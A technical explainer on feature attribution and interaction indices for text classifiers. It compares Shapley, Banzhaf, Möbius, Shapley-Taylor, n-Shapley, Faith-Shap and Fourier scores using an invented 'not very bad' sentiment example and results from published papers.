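# Feature interaction scores for explaining text models: definitions, cost and failure points

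## What a sum of word scores leaves out

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a number for each label it can assign, such as how strongly a film review counts as positive. Feature attribution explains one such number by dividing it among the parts of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this as the narrow task of giving each feature one contribution to a single prediction. In text, the features are usually words, and their scores are often shown by colouring each word in the sentence. A feature interaction score is instead given to a pair or larger group of words, and measures how far their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The standard reason for wanting such a score is negation, since "not" carries little sentiment of its own but can turn a complaint into mild praise.

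Word scores are still commonly used. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied them to a detector of toxic comments. In comments that the detector rightly flagged, insults and emotionally loaded words scored high. In some harmless comments that it wrongly flagged, the high score went to a single swear word or piece of political jargon that was not toxic in context. A moderator can see from these scores which word raised the detector's output, but not whether the neighbouring words changed that word's effect.

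### Removing words and recording the output

Many attribution methods remove parts of the input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 such methods and traced the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares otherwise similar cases with and without some circumstance. They define each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results into scores.

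A feature is any unit of the input that an analyst can keep or remove, such as a token (the word or word fragment that a language model takes as its basic unit), a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. The value function, v(S), is the model's output when the analyst keeps only the features in the set S and removes the rest by a stated method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that most models cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input. The analyst therefore usually has to replace the removed features with something, and the choice of replacement can change v(S).

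The phrase "not very bad" has three words and therefore eight subsets, each written with a blank in place of any missing word. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this phrase to introduce its own method, but the numbers below are for an invented classifier. Its output is the positive-sentiment logit, the logarithm of the odds that the text is positive. A logit of zero favours neither label, and a negative logit favours the negative label.

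| Words kept (invented example) | v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| bad | −2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, bad | 1 |
| very, bad | −3 |
| not, very, bad | 0.6 |

The full phrase comes out faintly positive: a logit of 0.6 is a probability of about 0.65.

### The Shapley value of each word

Suppose the analyst wants one number per word. Adding "bad" to an empty text changes the output by −2, and adding it to "not" changes the output by +2, so a single number for "bad" needs some rule for averaging. Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee built the widely used SHAP method on it. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

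φ(i) = Σ w(S) · (v(S+i) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In words: add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, write the same average in two stages, first over all subsets of one size and then over the sizes, each size counting equally. With three words, the change on arriving first has weight 1/3, the change on arriving after one particular other word has weight 1/6, and the change on arriving last has weight 1/3.

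| Word (invented example) | Arrives first | Arrives after one other word | Arrives last | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1 | −1 after "very", +3 after "bad" | +3.6 | 1.2 |
| very | 0 | 0 after "not", −1 after "bad" | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| bad | −2 | +2 after "not", −3 after "very" | +1.6 | −0.3 |

The score for "not" is −1/3 − 1/6 + 3/6 + 3.6/3 = 1.2. The three scores sum to 0.6, which is the output for the full phrase minus the output with every word removed. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and attribution researchers often call it completeness.

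Lundberg and Lee also argued that, among explanations that consist of a constant and one number per feature, only the Shapley values match the full output, give absent features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution the same or larger in every context. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, corrects parts of their argument and proves uniqueness again under four conditions, including a form of symmetry. A different averaging rule would therefore have to give up one of these properties. It still would not recover the missing information, because a constant and three word scores are only four numbers and the value function has eight.

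### Equal scores for unlike words

"Very" and "bad" both score −0.3, so their scores don't reflect how differently they affect the logit. "Very" has no effect by itself and never changes the logit by more than 1, while "bad" lowers it by as much as 3 in one context and raises it by 2 in another.

The scores also fail to show the negation. "Not" scores 1.2, as a mildly approving word would in a model that simply adds up its words. Someone who used the three scores to predict the values of shorter texts would expect 1.2 for "not" alone and −0.6 for "very bad", but the actual values are −1 and −3. The sums match the value function for the empty text and the full phrase, where efficiency guarantees it, but for none of the six subsets in between.

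The two-word text "not bad", without "very", shows how this happens. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of −1 and 3, which is 1. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of −2 and 2, which is 0, the same score as a word with no effect. The Shapley values split the interaction between the two words equally, and the half given to "bad" exactly cancels the effect "bad" has alone.

Chen and colleagues discuss a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." They expect "not" to have a value near zero in isolation, although it does much to make the sentence negative. They give this as a reason to average over contexts rather than score each word alone. The average does give "not" some weight, but it doesn't show whether that weight came from "heartwarming" or from "sucks".

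Scores for simple formulas lose information in the same way. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, compares x1 + x2 + x3 with x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point where all three variables equal 1. Both functions return 3, and if the variables are independent with mean zero, every variable has a Shapley value of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x2 changes the second function twice as much. A more pointed example is an admissions rule, g + d − 2gd, where g codes the applicant's gender and d the department, each as 1 or −1, and the applicant is admitted if the result is above zero. An applicant with both at 1 gets 0 and is rejected. Under the same assumptions, the Shapley values for gender and department are both 0, although the applicant would have been admitted if only the gender had been different.

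Other attribution methods have the same loss as Shapley values. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied Integrated Gradients, a method that works from derivatives, to a small network that computes "exclusive or", where the output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The input with both features off and the input with both on received identical scores. Both outputs are near zero, but with both features off there was no effect, while with both on two positive effects cancelled.

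Features with nearly equal scores can behave differently in trained models as well as in the invented example. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect alone with its effect when all the other features are present, and labels the feature accordingly. Across eight tabular datasets and six model families, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. Under the same rules, "very" in the invented example would be labelled amplified (0 alone, −0.4 in context) and "bad" reversed (−2 alone, 1.6 in context). The percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as a relevant effect, and may not be similar for words.

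### Non-additive interaction and the mixed difference

The vocabulary for what the scores lose comes from statistics. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces it to the farm experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in the 1840s. These used factorial designs, which test every combination of treatments. In the 1920s, Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs could give information about interactions. The eight-row table above is a factorial design with words as the treatments.

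Their survey starts from the regression formula w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2. The terms w1·x1 and w2·x2 are main effects, the part of each feature's effect that does not depend on the other features. The product term is the interaction. In the invented example, with blanks as the reference, a word's main effect is how much it changes the model's output for an otherwise empty text. The main effects are −1 for "not", 0 for "very" and −2 for "bad".

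However, an interaction can take forms other than a product, so the general definition does not specify one. A function f contains a statistical non-additive interaction among a set of features if we cannot write f as a sum of functions, one for each feature in the set, where each function omits its corresponding feature. For example, "not" and "bad" do not interact in v if v is the sum of a function that does not depend on "not" and a function that does not depend on "bad". Both functions may depend on "very" in any way.

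The test for a pair needs four runs of the model. For features i and j, and a fixed set S of other words to keep, the mixed difference is

v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

Any function that does not depend on i has the same value at S+i+j as at S+j, and the same value at S+i as at S. Those values enter with opposite signs and cancel. The same happens to any function that does not depend on j, so a sum of two such functions gives exactly zero, and whatever is left over is non-additive. For "not" and "bad" with "very" removed:

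1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4

"Not" alone lowers the logit by 1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 2, so an additive classifier would give "not bad" a logit of −3. The invented classifier gives it a logit of 1, which is 4 higher. This difference is also the change in the effect of "bad", from −2 without "not" to +2 with it.

The mixed difference depends on the context S. With "very" kept, the mixed difference for "not" and "bad" is 0.6 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.6. For "not" and "very", it is 0 when "bad" is absent and 0.6 when "bad" is present. The definition requires a nonzero result in only one context, so "not" and "very" interact as well, although the text "not very" alone doesn't show it. The difference of 0.6 between contexts is an interaction among all three words, since no sum of functions of two words each could produce it. A longer text has many more contexts for every pair, and interaction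 indices weight them differently.

The definition is not specific to language. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu illustrate it with ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If zero stands for a removed feature, the mixed difference at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. With both features at 1, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though the function is the same and contains an interaction. A mixed difference depends only on the four points used to compute it, so a zero for one text does not mean the classifier is additive on another.

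A mixed difference is positive when the output for two features together is higher than their separate effects would add up to, and negative when it is lower. The sign is easy to misread as sentiment, which it doesn't measure. In the invented example, "very" and "bad" have a mixed difference of −3 − 0 + 2 + 0 = −1 on an otherwise empty text, because the pair lowers the logit by one unit more than the two words do separately. Here the interaction and the phrase both happen to be negative. In a sentiment example from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, however, "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction, although both words are negative and so is their combined effect. This always happens when two negative words together lower the output by less than the sum of their separate effects.

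Janizek and colleagues tested a real counterpart to the invented phrase, "this movie was not bad", on two trained sentiment classifiers that are now old and small. DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, labelled the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network trained from scratch labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These scores come from derivatives rather than from four runs of the model, and one sentence is not enough to show that the lack of a negation pattern caused the error. Still, this kind of check fits the argument in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of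 this kind needs fixing.

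## Interaction indices computed over subsets of words

The mixed difference for "not" and "bad" in the invented phrase is 4 with "very" removed and 4.6 with "very" kept. A single score for the pair has to combine these two values, and in a thirty-word sentence each pair has 2^28 contexts, about 268 million. An interaction index is a rule that turns the value function into one score for each set of words. Common indices differ in how they weight the contexts and how they handle interactions among more words than the analyst wants to report.

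The older indices come from game theory. Owen proposed a pairwise index in 1972. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) recounts, Grabisch extended the idea to larger groups of players in 1997, and Grabisch and Roubens supplied axioms for it in 1999.

### Möbius coefficients

The simplest index uses the empty text as its only context. The Möbius coefficient of a set S, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is

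a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself. It is the part of the output that appears only when every word in S is present. For a single word this is the main effect, and for a pair it is the mixed difference on an otherwise empty text. In the invented example the words get −1 ("not"), 0 ("very") and −2 ("bad"), and the pairs get 4 ("not" and "bad"), −1 ("very" and "bad") and 0 ("not" and "very"). For all three words, take the full output and subtract what the smaller groups account for: 0.6 − (−1 + 0 − 2 + 4 − 1 + 0) = 0.6. The smaller groups happen to cancel exactly, which is an accident of the invented numbers.

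A text's output is the sum of the coefficients of every group of words in it. For "very bad", the sum is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. The coefficients therefore contain all the information in the value function.

There are usually many ways to write a model as a sum of single-word terms, pair terms and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a value function v determines one such sum, provided that v(S) depends only on the words in S and equals the model's output when S is the full text. The terms in that sum are the Möbius coefficients of v.

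Every index in this section is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, and only the weights differ. A unanimity game is a function that returns 1 if all the words in some set R are present and 0 otherwise. Every value function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient, so a linear index's scores for these games determine its score for every function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), a dissertation, uses the same decomposition to prove that the Shapley value is unique.

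Möbius coefficients have several drawbacks as explanations. A text of n words has 2^n − 1 of them, which is about a million for a twenty-word sentence and too many to read. The coefficient for "not" and "bad" describes a two-word text, although the analyst usually wants to know what the pair does inside a sentence. High-order coefficients also add and subtract many outputs, so small errors in those outputs can accumulate. If the analyst drops the high orders, part of the output is lost. In the invented example, the coefficients for single words and pairs sum to 0, so the whole prediction of 0.6 is missing.

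### Averaging over the rest of the text

The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index both average the mixed difference over contexts. For a set S of any size, the mixed difference in a context T is

D(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T + L)

where L runs over the subsets of S. For a pair this is the four-run formula from the previous section. Each index is then a sum of w(T) · D(S, T) over all contexts T that contain no word of S, with these weights:

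Shapley interaction: w(T) = |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!

Banzhaf interaction: w(T) = 1 / 2^(n − |S|)

The Shapley index gives each context size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight. A pair in a three-word phrase has only two contexts, one of each size, so both indices weight each context by one half. "Not" and "bad" score (4 + 4.6)/2 = 4.3, "very" and "bad" score (−1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.7, and "not" and "very" score (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.

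The Shapley and Banzhaf weights differ greatly for a pair of words in a 100-word review. The Shapley weights give the same total weight, 1/99, to each possible number of kept words, from 0 to all 98 of the others. The Banzhaf weights put more than 95% of the total on contexts that keep between 39 and 59 of those 98 words. A Banzhaf score for a long text therefore mostly reflects how the pair interacts when about half of the other words are missing.

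The Shapley interaction score for a pair of words also equals the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. Grabisch and Roubens used this property as an axiom called recursion. With "bad" present, "not" raises the output by 3 or 3.6, depending on whether "very" is already present, for an average of 3.3. With "bad" absent, "not" always lowers the output by 1, so the interaction score is 3.3 − (−1) = 4.3.

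The index is still used, for example in *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), which computed it for models that predict the properties of molecules. Its main drawback is that its scores do not sum to the output. In the invented example, the three Shapley values already sum to 0.6, and the pair scores add another 3.9, for a total of 4.5. This counts interactions twice, because each Shapley value already includes a share of every interaction that its word takes part in. Someone who shows both sets of scores in one chart should say that they are not parts of one total.

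The excess grows with the order of the interaction. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* calculates that, for an output that appears only when all n words are present, the pair scores alone sum to n/2 times the output, which is five times the output for ten words.

Banzhaf scores do not sum to the output even for single words. "Not", "very" and "bad" have Banzhaf values of 1.15, −0.35 and −0.35, a total of 0.45. The index does have a property called 2-efficiency, which means that when two features are merged, the merged feature's score with another feature equals the sum of the two separate scores. If the analyst treats "very bad" as one feature, its mixed difference with "not" is 0.6 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.6, and the Banzhaf scores of "not" with the two separate words also sum to 4.3 + 0.3 = 4.6. This property is useful for text because a model's tokenizer may split one word into several pieces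 for reasons that don't matter to a reader.

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue for the Banzhaf interaction index in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. Their first example is a film review that ends by calling the film "not a bad movie". LIME, a method that fits a simple additive function to the model's outputs on altered copies of a text, gave both "not" and "bad" strongly negative scores, although the model would have classified the review as negative without either word. They proved that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one with 2-efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity, and a score for the full set of words equal to its Möbius coefficient. Monotonicity, which is hard to object to, means that if a group's mixed difference is at least as large under one model as under another in every context, and larger in some, its score is larger too. Anyone who wants to divide up a prediction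 needs scores with the correct total, but for other uses the other conditions may matter more.

### Scores that sum to the output

To make the scores sum correctly, an index has to take account of the highest order that the analyst will report, here called k. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed one such index in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Groups of fewer than k words keep their Möbius coefficients. Groups of exactly k words get a weighted sum of mixed differences, with

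w(T) = (k/n) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A random process gives the same result: put the words in a random order and take the mixed difference for the group in the context of the words that come before all of its members. For "not" and "bad", the context contains "very" only if "very" comes first of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. The score is therefore (2/3) · 4 + (1/3) · 4.6 = 4.2. The other pairs get −0.8 and 0.2, the single words keep −1, 0 and −2, and the total is 0.6.

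The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg correct the Shapley interactions instead, where n is the highest order reported, not the number of words. At order 2, the pair scores are the Shapley interactions, and each word's score is its Shapley value minus half of every pair score that involves the word. The score for "not" is 1.2 − (4.3 + 0.3)/2 = −1.1, the score for "very" is −0.1 and the score for "bad" is −2.1. Each further order adds a correction to the lower-order scores, with multipliers from the Bernoulli numbers. At order 3, the score for "not" and "bad" becomes 4.3 − 0.6/2 = 4, and the score for "not" becomes −1.1 + 0.6/6 = −1. These scores equal the Möbius coefficients, as they always do when the order equals the number of words.

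The third approach is regression. Lundberg and Lee had already used the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit, in which a sum of word scores approximates v(S) over all subsets. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extended the sum to groups of up to k words and kept the same weights. Their scores E(T) minimise

Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(T))², with μ(S) proportional to (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

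where the inner sum runs over all groups T inside S with at most k words. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces an exact match there. For the invented phrase the order-2 scores are 4.3, −0.7 and 0.3 for the pairs and −1.1, −0.1 and −2.1 for the words.

| Invented example | not | very | bad | not + bad | very + bad | not + very | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
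| Möbius, up to pairs | −1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values and interactions | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Banzhaf values and interactions | 1.15 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 4.35 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

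Apart from the double counting, these rows differ in how they treat the 0.6 that belongs to all three words. Shapley-Taylor adds a third of it to each pair's score. Faith-Shap adds half of it to each pair's score and subtracts a sixth from each word's score. Order-2 Faith-Shap scores therefore miss all six partial texts by exactly 0.1. For example, they predict −1.1 for "not" instead of −1, 1.1 for "not bad" instead of 1, and −2.9 for "very bad" instead of −3. Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for the three single words and miss each two-word text by 0.2. Word scores alone were off by 2.2 for "not".

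### Weights on the orders above the limit

The indices differ more than the table suggests. Three of them match on every pair only because the phrase has three words.

To see why, suppose the analyst keeps each of the other words independently with probability p. The expected mixed difference for "not" and "bad" is then 4 + 0.6p, since "very" is the only other word. The Möbius coefficient is the value at p = 0, and Tsai and colleagues collect the corresponding results for the other indices. The Banzhaf interaction is the value at p = 1/2. The other three indices are averages over p from 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction weights all values of p equally, order-2 Faith-Shap weights them by 6p(1 − p), and order-2 Shapley-Taylor weights them by 2(1 − p), which favours sparse contexts. Because 4 + 0.6p is linear, each index depends only on its average value of p, which is 1/2 for Banzhaf, Shapley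 and Faith-Shap, and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

A fourth word adds a term in p², and the agreement ends. In general, a Möbius coefficient for t words enters the score of each pair among them with a weight equal to the average of p^(t − 2):

| Words in the Möbius coefficient | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
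| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

The weights in the Banzhaf column shrink fastest as the group grows, and those in the Shapley column shrink slowest. A ten-word interaction therefore adds almost nothing to the Banzhaf pair scores. A group of t words contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and only the Shapley-Taylor weights sum to exactly one over those pairs.

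If a model outputs 1 when all ten words are present and 0 otherwise, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley both assign the pairs scores that total more than 1 and offset the excess with negative scores for single words. Faith-Shap gives each pair about 0.055 and each word about −0.145, while the n-Shapley values of order 2 give each pair 0.111 and each word −0.4. Adding a word never lowers this output, so a reader who takes a negative score to mean that it does will be wrong about all ten words. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* raises a similar objection using the function x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, where each variable is 1 if the feature is present. Correcting the Shapley values for the pair interactions leaves each feature with a main effect of 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3, but its formulas give 1 − c/6). This is negative for large c, even though each feature adds 1 by itself. Faith-Shap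 gives the same result for three features, so the objection applies to it too.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores all recover the same terms if the model has no interactions above the chosen order, because all the higher coefficients are then zero. So if two of these indices disagree at order 2, the model must have interactions among three or more words. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because higher-order terms can cancel. When Bordt and von Luxburg raised the order for a random forest that predicts income from tabular data, its explanation kept changing, and they concluded that the forest relied on interactions of very high order.

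### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier coefficient compares texts that keep an even number of the words in S with texts that keep an odd number. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write it as

F(S) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of the text. For "not" and "bad", the texts with both words or neither have outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 0.6, which sum to 1.6. The texts with exactly one of the two sum to −7. The coefficient is (1.6 + 7)/8 = 1.075. Multiplying by (−2)² gives 4.3, the Banzhaf interaction, and for a set of any size the factor is (−2)^|S|. The two indices contain the same information on different scales.

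The change of scale is useful because the squared Fourier coefficients of all nonempty sets sum to the variance of the output over all subsets of the text. In the invented example this variance is 1.589. The pair "not" and "bad" accounts for 1.156 of it (73%), and the single words together account for 25%. No other index here shows so simply how much each group matters, and an algorithm can build a short list of groups by keeping the largest coefficients, without adjusting for overlap. Butler and colleagues also give formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into all the other indices, so an analyst can use Fourier coefficients to search for groups and then report the results as any other index.

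Fourier coefficients are hard to interpret, though. A single word's coefficient has the opposite sign to its average effect. For example, "not" raises the output by 1.15 on average, but its coefficient is −0.575. The coefficients also sum to the output for the empty text rather than the output for the text being explained.

### The axioms and what each index lacks

Proponents usually defend an index by the axioms it satisfies. Linearity means that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry means that two words the model treats identically get identical scores. Dummy means that a word has no interactions if it never changes the output. Efficiency means the same as it does for word scores, except that the total includes every score up to the chosen order.

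Papers name these conditions differently. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* uses "null" for the condition on a word with no effect, and "dummy" for the stronger condition that a word adding the same amount in every context must receive exactly that amount. It also separates symmetry from anonymity, the stronger requirement that relabelling the features changes nothing. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* uses both stronger conditions but calls them "dummy" and "symmetry", while Tsai and colleagues use the weaker ones.

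For single-word scores, linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency leave only the Shapley value. A unanimity game on r words shows why. The words outside the group get zero, the r words inside it are interchangeable, and their scores must sum to 1, so each gets 1/r. Now allow pair scores as well. Symmetry gives every word in the group the same score s and every pair the same score q, and efficiency requires

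r · s + (r(r − 1)/2) · q = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, s and q. For a group of four words, Shapley-Taylor has s = 0 and q = 1/6, Faith-Shap has s = −1/5 and q = 3/10, and the n-Shapley values of order 2 have s = −1/4 and q = 1/3. All three satisfy the four axioms, so a further condition is needed to single out any one of them.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | What else determines it |
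| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius | yes | only if all orders are reported | the empty text as the only context |
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | recursion from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | recursion from Banzhaf values; 2-efficiency |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | interaction distribution |
| n-Shapley | yes | yes | the Bernoulli-number correction |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | faithfulness, the best weighted fit |
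| Fourier | yes | no | even-odd comparison over all subsets |

Interaction distribution, the extra axiom for Shapley-Taylor, requires that a unanimity game on a set T give a score of zero to every smaller group inside T, unless that group has exactly k words. With k = 2, this keeps a ten-word interaction out of the scores of single words but assigns all of it to the pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that this puts too much into the top-order scores and makes the lower-order scores depend only on the empty context. Faithfulness avoids this by fitting all the partial texts at once. But their uniqueness theorem applies only among indices that solve a weighted regression of this kind, and someone who doesn't care about predicting partial texts has no reason to accept that restriction.

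They also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights all subsets equally in the regression and satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. Its top-order scores are the ordinary Banzhaf interactions. This is consistent with *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007), which notes that the Banzhaf interaction arises from an approximation problem posed by Hammer and Holzman.

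Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing a word-score method means choosing which axioms to keep. The same is true for interactions, but the familiar axioms no longer determine a single index.

### AND, OR and XOR

Three functions of three words show what the choice means. AND returns 1 when all three words are present, as with a fixed phrase that has no meaning unless it is complete. OR returns 1 when at least one is present, as when any one of three insults is enough for a toxicity detector to flag the text. XOR returns 1 when an odd number are present, roughly as with stacked negations, where each "not" reverses the effect of the others. All three functions give the full text a value of 1 and the empty text a value of 0, and each gives every word a Shapley value of 1/3.

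| Scores for three words | AND | OR | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius: word, pair, triple | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −2, 4 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf interaction: pair | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2: word, pair | 0, 0.33 | 1, −0.67 | 1, −0.67 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2: word, pair | −0.17, 0.5 | 0.83, −0.5 | 0.33, 0 |
| Fourier: nonzero coefficients for nonempty sets | 7 | 7 | 1 |

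For an AND of three words, the pair scores are positive under every index except the Möbius coefficients, which are zero for every pair and nonzero only for the triple.

Averaging hides the interactions in three-word XOR. The mixed difference for any pair is −2 with the third word absent and +2 with it present. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions average these to zero, the same score they give two words that don't interact at all. Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero, and gives each word 1/3, as it would for a model that simply adds 1/3 per word. This is the best fit available at order 2, but it is poor. It predicts 1/3 for a single word, where the true value is 1, and 2/3 for two words, where the true value is 0. The majority function, which returns 1 when at least two of the three words are present, gets the same Faith-Shap scores. Anyone who reports Faith-Shap scores should also report how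 well they fit the model, because the fit can't be determined from the scores alone.

Shapley-Taylor avoids the zeros but gives OR and XOR the same scores at order 2. For a function that treats all words alike, these scores depend only on the outputs for single words and for the full text. Those outputs are all 1 for both OR and XOR, although the two functions give different outputs for every two-word text.

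Cancellation also happens with more than three words. Suppose the output depends only on how many of the n words are present. The Shapley interaction for every pair is then the change in output from adding the last word, minus the change from adding the first, divided by n − 1. The changes from adding the words in between cancel out. For a majority function of three or more words, the first and last changes are both zero, so every pair scores zero, as *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* points out. The same paper finds that the sum of a majority function's Shapley interactions of all sizes grows in magnitude without limit and keeps changing sign as words are added, even though the output never exceeds 1.

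OR causes a different problem. The rule is simple, but its Möbius coefficient is nonzero for every nonempty subset of the words. With ten interchangeable insults there are 1,023 such coefficients, alternating between 1 and −1 with the size of the subset. An analyst who saw them might conclude that the model had learned an elaborate tenth-order pattern, when it had only learned that one insult is enough. Shapley interactions handle this better, assigning −1/9 to each pair. The OR interaction, an index made for this case, describes the ten-word OR with a single nonzero coefficient, and Butler and colleagues derived a conversion to it from Fourier coefficients. Likewise, AND has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, and XOR has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant. Whether a model looks simple therefore depends partly on the index, and a claim that it uses only a few interactions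 means little unless the index is named.

### Disagreements about the sign

Two indices can disagree about whether a pair interacts positively or negatively. Tsai and colleagues invented a task for eleven people in which a group of s people produces s − 0.1 · s(s − 1)/2, except that a person working alone produces nothing. They argue that an index should assign about 1 to each person and −0.1 to each pair, since each additional pair slightly reduces output.

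| Eleven-person task, order 2 | Person | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because a person alone produces nothing. It then divides the full group's output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets a positive score of 0.1. The Shapley interaction is zero because neither the first person to arrive nor the last adds anything.

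The example in the Faith-Shap paper favours the paper's own index. The pattern in the example breaks at exactly one person, where Shapley-Taylor is exact and Faith-Shap predicts 0.95 instead of 0. For text, however, Faith-Shap's error seems more tolerable. Few people need to know how a classifier scores a single word of a review on its own, and an index that fixes its word scores to match those single-word inputs can distort every pair score in the full review.

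Results on actual reviews are older and mostly anecdotal. Tsai and colleagues ran Faith-Shap on a BERT classifier that predicts the probability that a film review is positive, and published pairs they found interesting. "Never" and "forgot" scored 0.818 in a favourable review, "only" and "good" scored −0.375 in an unfavourable one, and "appalling" and "waste" scored 0.357 in another. The last pair, like "bad" and "awful", has a positive interaction although both words are negative.

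*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* applies its index to a small convolutional network on a hundred test sentences. The negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. In another review, "crisp" and the opening word "A" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" has almost no effect by itself. The paper suggests that the model gives "crisp" more weight at the start of a review. That may be right, but the score shows only that the two words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Removing "A" also changes more than one thing about the sentence.

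## The joint effect of a phrase and the interaction inside it

Papers on text models use the name "interaction score" for two different quantities. One is the mixed difference, or some average of it, as in the indices above. The other is the joint effect, which is the total change in the output that a group of words produces, including each word's individual effect. In the invented example, the joint effect of "not" and "bad" is 1, because the logit is 0 for an empty text and 1 for "not bad". Their interaction is 4. A reader who sees both numbers under the same name could easily conclude that the methods disagree.

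In an otherwise empty text, the joint effect of a pair is the two main effects plus the mixed difference, which here is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. For a larger group, it is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the group's subsets.

An analyst can also measure a joint effect by removing the group from the full text. Removing "not" and "bad" from the full phrase leaves "very", which has a logit of 0, so the joint effect measured this way is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

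| Pair (invented example) | Joint effect, keeping only the pair | Joint effect, removing only the pair | Interaction, third word removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not + bad | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| very + bad | −3 | 1.6 | −1 |
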